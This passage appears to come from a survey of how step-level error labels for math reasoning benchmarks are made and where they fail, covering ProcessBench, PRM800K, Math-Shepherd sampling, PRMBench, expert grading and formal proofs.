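An expert can therefore count a gap as an error if they think the argument needs the missing part, whereas Yeadon and colleagues did not count missing proofs as errors. Olympiad problems often depend on proofs, so part of the 51.8% for Omni-MATH may come from missing arguments rather than false statements. Zheng and colleagues didn't ask for error types, so the published labels don't distinguish the two.

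The guidelines also don't cover mistakes that a solution later corrects. Read literally, they count the first slip as the first error, even if the next step corrects it. Yeadon and colleagues faced a similar problem, which was the largest source of disagreement in their pilot study. Under their rule, trying an approach and dropping it is not an error, but a false statement made along the way is. The problem matters more for recent reasoning models, which often try an idea and abandon it, than for most of the 2024 models in ProcessBench.

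### Why only the first error has a label

After a mistake, it is unclear what makes a later step correct. In the cosine example, step 4 is a true statement about cosine, and step 5 follows from it. But both build on a false result, and step 5 gives the wrong answer. Zheng and colleagues avoid the question by asking only for the first error.

Other researchers have tried to label the later steps. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) treats all of them as incorrect when it analyses ProcessBench, but acknowledges that this may not reflect how reasoning works. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, counts a later step as correct if it doesn't rely on the earlier mistake or if it corrects that mistake. Step 5 in the cosine solution would be wrong under both rules, while step 4 is debatable under the second.

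Marking only the first error is simpler, but the label doesn't record how serious that error is. Suppose a solution makes a harmless rounding slip in step 2 and a fatal logical mistake in step 6. A judge that overlooks the slip and explains the fatal mistake gets no credit, while one that spots only the slip gets full credit. The label also doesn't show whether the rest of the solution would work if the first error were fixed. A pair benchmark designed to reward the more nearly correct response would need that information.

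### Does agreement remove the hard cases?

Discarding solutions must remove some difficult cases. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded solutions may include particularly hard problems, and that some of the remaining labels may be wrong. But the voting rule removes only certain kinds of difficulty. If the experts are split between two steps, one step gets at least three of the five votes, so the solution stays in. The rule discards a solution for lack of agreement only if the experts give at least three different answers.

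Suppose each expert independently names the right step with probability 60%, and the remaining votes split equally among one or more wrong steps.

| Where the other 40% of votes go | Solutions discarded | Wrong labels among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| One other step | 0% | 32% |
| Two other steps | 20% | 15% |
| Four other steps | 28% | 5% |

The rule works well when mistaken experts choose different steps, but badly when they tend to choose the same wrong one. The 60% accuracy figure is an assumption about hard cases. The experts agreed immediately on most of the easier solutions, and those labels are much more reliable.

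Annotators can easily split between two neighbouring steps. In Yeadon and colleagues' pilot study, six annotators read the same 18 physics solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. Agreement on the step rose to 64% when a difference of one step was allowed. ProcessBench's experts agreed more often, although the published figures leave out the solutions the team discarded. On the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that the team kept, pairs of the first three experts agreed at most 65% of the time on average.

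### Disputed labels

There appears to be no systematic re-audit of ProcessBench. The closest thing is an appendix to *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), which disputes individual labels. In a word problem about cherry and cheese danishes, the experts marked step 4, but the appendix places the mistake in step 5. In a probability problem, the experts marked step 2, but according to the appendix, the solution had already counted some combinations more than once in step 1. In a third problem, about remainders, a solution misidentifies a pattern in one step and applies it in the next, and either step could count as the error.

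The paper concludes that exact matching is too strict and accepts a prediction within one step of the label. This fits the physics annotators' experience, but it also makes guessing easier. In a nine-step solution, a random guess is about three times as likely to fall within one step of the label as to match it exactly. The paper also evaluates its own model, whose score could rise under the looser rule.

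It also added a stricter requirement that the judge correct the error and reach a valid solution, because some judges had named the right step without understanding it. In a problem about handshakes, a judge marked the same step as the experts, which ProcessBench counts as a success, but then changed the answer to 22 when the correct answer is 12.

The appendix discusses only a few chosen cases, so it doesn't show how common disputed labels are. Zheng and colleagues don't seem to have replied to it, though their paper warns that some error locations may be wrong, especially for olympiad problems.

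The judges' scores give a rough upper limit on the share of wrong labels. On Omni-MATH, o1-mini named exactly the labelled step in 74.8% of the flawed solutions, without seeing the reference solutions that the experts had. The flawed solutions average nearly nine steps, so o1-mini would seldom match a wrong label by chance. Unless it tends to make the same mistakes as the experts, at most about a quarter of these labels can be wrong. The true share is probably well below that, since some of the mismatches must be o1-mini's own errors.

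## Other ways of labelling steps and proofs

ProcessBench had three to five experts label each solution. That is feasible for 3,400 solutions, but not for the hundreds of thousands that developers use to train a reward model. Larger sets of step labels usually come from one annotator per solution or from automatic methods.

### Hired annotators: PRM800K

The best-known large set of human step labels is OpenAI's PRM800K. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) hired annotators to rate each step of a model's solutions to MATH problems. The annotators gave a step +1 if it was correct and useful, −1 if it was wrong, and 0 if it wasn't wrong but made no progress.

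The documentation of *PRM800K* includes a labelled solution to a problem about the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. (20! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20.) The correct reasoning is short:

1. 200,000 = 2⁶ × 5⁵.
2. 20! contains 18 factors of 2 and four factors of 5.
3. The greatest common factor is therefore 2⁶ × 5⁴ = 40,000.

The model's solution has 16 steps. The first two only announce a plan, and the annotator gave each a 0. The third claims that 200,000 = 2⁵ × 10⁴ = 2⁹ × 5⁴, but 2⁵ × 10⁴ is 320,000, so the annotator gave the step −1, then rated four alternative versions of it. The next ten steps factorise 20! correctly but have no label, because labelling ends at the first error.

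The annotator spent 278 seconds on this solution and gave seven ratings, or about 40 seconds per rating. At that pace, 800,000 labels would take nearly 9,000 hours, though this example may not be typical.

Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 labels and kept about 800,000. To qualify, annotators had to rate 30 test questions and agree with the team's ratings at least 75% of the time. The team later mixed the same solutions into every annotator's work to check that they still agreed with its ratings. Annotators could also report a problem as broken, so they might catch a wrong answer key that a program would accept.

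Some of the labels are still wrong. On the project page for RewardMATH, the benchmark introduced in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, Kim and colleagues (2024) mention findings that about 20% of PRM800K's annotations are incorrect. They don't say there who found this or whether the figure refers to steps or whole solutions. The figure is plausible given the 75% pass mark, but how much it matters depends on the kind of mistake. Confusing 0 with −1 moves the labelled position of the first error, while confusing 0 with +1 doesn't.

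### Why the audit flagged so few RewardBench pairs

In *RewardBench*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) built 447 mathematics pairs from this dataset. The chosen response is a human-written reference solution, and the rejected one is an incorrect model solution from PRM800K. The benchmark's reasoning section also has 984 coding pairs, in which the correct and buggy programs often differ by only one or two tokens.

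In their statistical audit, Land and Bikel flagged only 4 of the 1,120 reasoning pairs to which they fitted a curve (0.4%), compared with 8.7% in JudgeBench. This suggests that the labels on these pairs are mostly right, but it is little evidence of how accurate PRM800K's step labels are. In the example above, the reference solution ends in 40,000 and the model's in 320,000. If the annotator had marked step 5 instead of step 3, the step label would be wrong, but the pair and its label would be the same. A wrong step label makes such a pair invalid only if it marks an error in a solution that has none, because both responses would then be correct.

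The pairs are also easy, and the best reward model at release scored 97.3% on the reasoning section. Lambert and colleagues did not filter for questions on which a model gives mixed answers, so they avoided one of the ways JudgeBench can end up with a higher share of faulty answer keys.

Easy pairs also give the audit less information. Land and Bikel removed 226 of the 1,346 reasoning pairs (17%, compared with 9% across all the benchmarks) before fitting, mostly because every generative model gave the same answer. On many of the remaining pairs, presumably only a few weak models disagreed with the label, which produces a rising curve and no flag. If strong models pick the chosen response for some reason other than its correctness, the audit can't distinguish a bad label from a good one.

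Writing style could be one such reason. Kim and colleagues point out that people often skip steps that models write out. A judge may therefore be able to tell the two solutions apart without checking either. *AceMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reward models, suggests that this difference may partly explain why accuracy on these pairs exceeds 95%.

RewardMATH removes much of the difference by having GPT-4 rewrite the correct solution. It also pairs that solution with nine incorrect ones, and a reward model gets the point only if it scores the correct solution above all nine. *AceMath* reports that most reward models score about 30% or less.

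Part of this drop comes from the format. A reward model that won each comparison 95% of the time, independently of the others, would win all nine only 63% of the time. But a model that scores 30% would win only about 87% of single comparisons if its wins were also independent, and fewer if its mistakes cluster on the same problems, so the comparisons themselves must also be harder. The ranking changes too. Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b, a small reward model near the top on RewardBench, scored lower on RewardMATH than the model that came last on RewardBench.

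### Labels from sampled continuations

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced annotators with sampled continuations. If a model continues the solution k times from a given step, that step's score is

c = (number of continuations that reach the correct answer) / k

Developers can use this score directly as a soft label or turn it into a hard label of valid or invalid. In the common version that *SCAN* (2025) describes, a step counts as valid if at least one continuation succeeds.

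In an invented example, a train leaves at 14:35 and arrives at 17:10, and the question is how many minutes the journey takes. The correct answer is 155. A model's solution runs:

- Step 1: From 14:35 to 17:35 is 3 hours, which is 160 minutes.
- Step 2: The train arrives 25 minutes before 17:35, so the journey takes 160 − 25 minutes.
- Step 3: The answer is 135.

Step 1 is wrong because three hours is 180 minutes. Suppose a model continues the solution eight times from each step. After step 1, five of the continuations convert the hours again, get 180 and reach 155. After step 2, only one corrects the mistake.

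| After step | Continuations that reach 155 | Label if one success is enough | Label if half must succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 8 | Valid | Valid |
| 2 | 1 of 8 | Valid | Invalid |
| 3 | 0 of 8 | Invalid | Invalid |

Both rules accept the incorrect step, so one places the first error one step too late and the other places it two steps too late. The score measures whether a model can still reach the answer from that step, and a capable model often can.

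Sampled labels also have the other faults of outcome labels. On the hawk question in JudgeBench, a continuation that calculates the length correctly gets no credit because the answer key is wrong, so valid steps towards the correct length, 209.1 m, would tend to look invalid. A verifier that marks a correct answer wrong also lowers the score of each step before it.

Lucky guesses raise a step's score. If a model guesses among ten options after a nonsensical step, each continuation has a 10% chance of matching the answer key, and the chance that at least one of eight matches is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. With 16 continuations, it is 81%. If a problem is so hard that the model solves it only 10% of the time from a valid step, all eight continuations would fail 43% of the time, and the step would then count as invalid. Because the success rate is the same in both cases, the two steps could not be distinguished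 by running more continuations.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* criticizes the sampled score because it depends on which model continues from a step, although the step's validity does not. Its remedy includes using a language model to check the text for reflection, which could help with cases like the train example.

Another remedy is to compare each step's score with the previous step's, as *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) does for a coding task. But the first step has no previous step, so the method accepts it if at least half of the continuations succeed. It would therefore still accept step 1 of the train solution.

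*Math-Shepherd* reports that its hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations by a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and that larger models gave better labels. In the coding study, people checked 450 step labels and corrected 46, or 10%. These error rates look moderate, but averages can hide poor performance on the steps that matter most. If 86% of the steps in a dataset were valid, calling every step valid would also be 86% accurate but would find no errors.

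### Sampled, model-judged and human labels compared

Zhang and colleagues got the best results on ProcessBench by training on human labels, followed by labels from a model that judged each step, and then sampled labels. However, the human labels were for different solutions from the other two kinds. Models trained on sampled labels, whether soft or hard, were much worse at locating errors than the model trained on the human labels in PRM800K.

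Zheng and colleagues found that on Omni-MATH, the Math-Shepherd reward model, trained on sampled labels, found 14% of the errors and accepted 73% of the sound solutions. The model trained on PRM800K did better on both, finding 30% and accepting 86%. Leniency alone doesn't explain the Math-Shepherd model's results, because a model that was merely too lenient would accept nearly every sound solution. The two models started from different base models, which may account for part of the gap.

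Reward models trained on human step labels don't always outperform those trained on automatic ones. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) tested reward models on 800 solutions, with step labels that combined checks by OpenAI's o1 with manual annotation. A model trained on PRM800K's human labels and one trained on Math-Shepherd's automatic labels both had an F1 of 0.758, while the paper's own model reached 0.828. The paper studies solutions in which a model reconsiders its earlier steps. Human labels that stop at the first error may have little advantage on such solutions, because they contain no examples of what happens after an error.

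Model-judged labels are cheap and can catch an invalid step even when the final answer is correct, but they are least reliable where the criterion is vague. *PRO-Step* (2026) used the reasoning model QwQ-32B to label the steps of a system that searches for information before it answers. The research team checked 50 of the system's runs by hand and agreed with 84% of the labels. The labels' agreement with those of a stronger model, measured by kappa, was 0.82 for steps that state an answer, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, where the labeller had to decide whether a thought added useful information. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of that comparison, so the 0.12 is a rough estimate.

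If one model writes a benchmark's labels, other models' scores measure how closely they agree with that model, and a judge that is better than the labelling model loses points wherever it is right and the label is wrong.

### Errors inserted on purpose

Benchmark builders can insert errors themselves to know where each one is. They start with a correct solution, change one step and record its position. *PRMBench* (2025) does this on a large scale, using a language model to rewrite solutions so that they contain specified types of error.

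PRMBench's results show why overall accuracy can mislead. In the category for missing prerequisites, Qwen2.5-Math-72B accepted 99.9% of the valid steps but caught only 3.3% of the invalid ones. GPT-4o accepted 88.8% and caught 34.7%. Qwen still had the higher overall accuracy, 79.5% to 78.2%, because about four in five steps were valid. PRMBench avoids this problem by averaging the F1 scores for valid and invalid steps, which puts GPT-4o ahead, 62.5 to 47.4.

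An inserted error can differ from the mistakes that models make on their own. Suppose a builder takes a correct solution to the train problem and changes "180 minutes" to "160 minutes" in step 1 but leaves 180 − 25 = 155 in the next step. A judge can find this error by noticing that the numbers don't match, without knowing how long three hours is. If the builder also changes the later steps to follow from 160, the solution looks more natural, but the answer is wrong, which the judge can discover by solving the problem.

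The change may also fail to introduce an error. If the builder changes "x is positive" to "x is not negative", the new statement is weaker but still true, and the argument may not need the stronger one. The label would then mark a sound step as invalid. The original solution must also be free of errors, or the first error may come before the one the builder inserted.

Symbolic logic avoids some of these problems. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) builds each step from supporting facts, a rule and a conclusion, and labels it by whether it is valid given the steps before it. If one step wrongly concludes that Tom the cat is a bird, a later step that applies the rule "all birds lay eggs" to Tom can still be valid. However, these chains of steps don't look much like the solutions a judge usually reads, although the paper also uses a model to translate them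 into ordinary language.

Experts can make inserted errors more realistic. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) had experts write flawed solutions to GPQA Diamond questions. For other parts of the collection, they prompted models to introduce flaws, which people then reviewed and sometimes rewrote.

This dealt with the flaws better than with the questions. Experts considered 382 of the 396 GPQA samples (96%) reliable, meaning that the question and its options were clear enough to use. In a set based on adversarially selected medical exam questions, only 222 of 319 samples (70%) passed, as did 63% of those about Lojban, an artificial language.

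*FindTheFlaws* focuses on errors serious enough to lead to a wrong conclusion, so it does little to test whether a judge can spot a false positive. A judge can often classify a solution as flawed just by working out the answer. Recchia and colleagues therefore also ask the judge to identify the error, then have a Claude model decide whether the judge's description matches the expert's. This tests the reasoning behind a verdict, but it again relies on a verifier that can misjudge a correct response.

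One of their coding tasks targets this weakness. Each item contains a program and an argument that reaches the right verdict on the program for the wrong reason. The judge has to explain what is wrong with the argument, so knowing whether the program works is not enough.

### Expert grading of hard solutions and proofs

Unlike PRM800K, *Hard2Verify* (2025) spends a great deal of time on a much smaller set of solutions, which are models' responses to very hard, open-ended mathematics problems. Most of the annotators had advanced graduate-level training in mathematics, and all had the official solutions for reference. The research team first labelled three responses itself and revised the instructions after discussing samples with the annotators. Each response then went through an initial annotation and three rounds of review. The whole process took more than 500 hours.

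Repeated review catches slips and misread instructions. But a reviewer who sees an existing label may simply accept it, so this process reveals less about how often experts disagree than ProcessBench's separate votes do. Seeing the official solution can also lead annotators to mistrust a valid argument that uses a different approach.

The labels in *Hard2Verify* show that models usually start correctly and go wrong after a few steps. Early steps are therefore valid more often than late ones, and a judge could use a step's position to guess its label without following the mathematics.

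If a problem asks for a proof, there is no final answer to check, so someone has to grade the argument. The Open Proof Corpus, released in 2025, contains more than 5,000 proofs written by language models and graded by people as correct or incorrect. Annotators who grade a whole proof don't have to divide it into steps or agree on where it first fails. But the grade contains less information, because a proof with one small gap and a proof with no real argument can get the same grade.

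Final answers are a poor substitute for such grades on hard problems. In ProcessBench, about half of the correct answers to Omni-MATH problems came from solutions with an invalid step. At that rate, a model that answered 60% of the problems correctly would have fully valid solutions to only about 30% of them.

### Formally checked proofs

A formal proof is written in a language, such as Lean, that lets a program check every inference. If the program accepts the proof, the conclusion follows from the assumptions. The program rejects any proof with a gap, so nobody has to decide whether a gap is acceptable.

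The program can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the question. Suppose the question asks for the smallest positive whole number divisible by both 4 and 6, which is 12. If the person or model translating the question into Lean leaves out "positive", the smallest such number is 0. The program would then accept a valid proof that the answer is 0 and reject any attempt to prove that it is 12. This is the formal equivalent of a wrong answer key, and noticing it takes someone who understands both versions.

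A similar problem arises when researchers use formal proofs to label ordinary solutions. A model first has to translate the solution into a formal language, and it may repair a faulty step or break a sound one as it does so. A failed translation also doesn't show that the solution was wrong. Formal proofs don't help with most of JudgeBench's knowledge questions, since facts such as how a virus kills a cell can't be derived from axioms.

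If a judge benchmark contained only formal proofs, the judge would be unnecessary, because a proof checker could already decide every case. Formal checking benefits judges only on questions where people have confirmed the formal statement and the formal proof is reliably linked to the text the judge reads.

### Which faults each method removes

The table compares the methods on the three faults of outcome labels.

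| Method | Wrong answer key | Verifier misreads the answer | Invalid steps behind a correct answer | Faults it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired annotators | Removed if the annotator notices | Removed | Mostly removed | Annotators' mistakes and disputes over where the error is |
| Sampled continuations | Kept | Kept | Often kept | Dependence on the model that continues the solution |
| Labels from a model judge | Removed if the model notices | Mostly removed | Partly removed | The labelling model's own errors |
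| Inserted errors | Removed if the original solution is sound | Removed for step labels | Removed if the original solution is sound | Unnatural or harmless errors |
| Expert review | Mostly removed | Removed | Mostly removed | Loss of cases that experts can't settle |
| Formal proofs | Replaced by the risk of a wrong formal statement | Removed | Removed | Errors in translation |

Sampling is the only method that keeps all three faults to a large degree, because it applies an outcome label to every continuation. The entries for hired annotators and experts depend on how much these people rely on the reference answer. An annotator who trusts a wrong reference answer may search a sound solution until something looks like an error, as the language models did when Yeadon and colleagues gave them false answers.

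### The case for outcome labels

Step labels are not always worth the time they take. A program can check thousands of answers against a key in seconds, whereas the PRM800K annotator took almost five minutes to label three steps of one solution. This speed also makes it practical to replace the questions regularly, which reduces the risk that models have seen them in training.

Outcome labels can work on questions that are too hard for people to follow. Finding the prime factors of a 200-digit number is very difficult, but a computer can check two proposed factors almost instantly by multiplying them. An expert might need days to check the reasoning that led to those factors, and might still miss a mistake. Expert labels tend to be least certain on the hardest solutions, as the disagreements in ProcessBench show.

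An outcome label also doesn't require agreement about what a valid step is, and researchers disagree about this a good deal. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) asked annotators for the first "major mistake", meaning a step that contains incorrect information or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. The steps before the mistake count as correct, and the mistake and all later steps count as incorrect. Step 2 of the train solution, which subtracts 25 from 160, is incorrect under this rule. It would be valid if the label depended only on whether a step follows from those before it, and it would have no label in PRM800K.

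*VersaPRM* (2025) uses yet another convention, in which a step that corrects an earlier mistake can count as good, and so can a reasonable attempt that leads nowhere. But a correct step counts as bad if checking it takes extensive effort, such as a detailed calculation. A judge that follows one of these conventions loses points on a benchmark that uses another, even if its analysis of the solution is correct. Under an outcome label, the train solution is incorrect because 135 is not 155.

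A benchmark of response pairs can also combine the two kinds of label. The builders could form the pairs from checked answers, then have people read only the chosen responses and remove those without a valid argument. At 278 seconds each, reading JudgeBench's 350 chosen responses would take about 27 hours, though questions from 14 disciplines would need several kinds of expert and probably more time.
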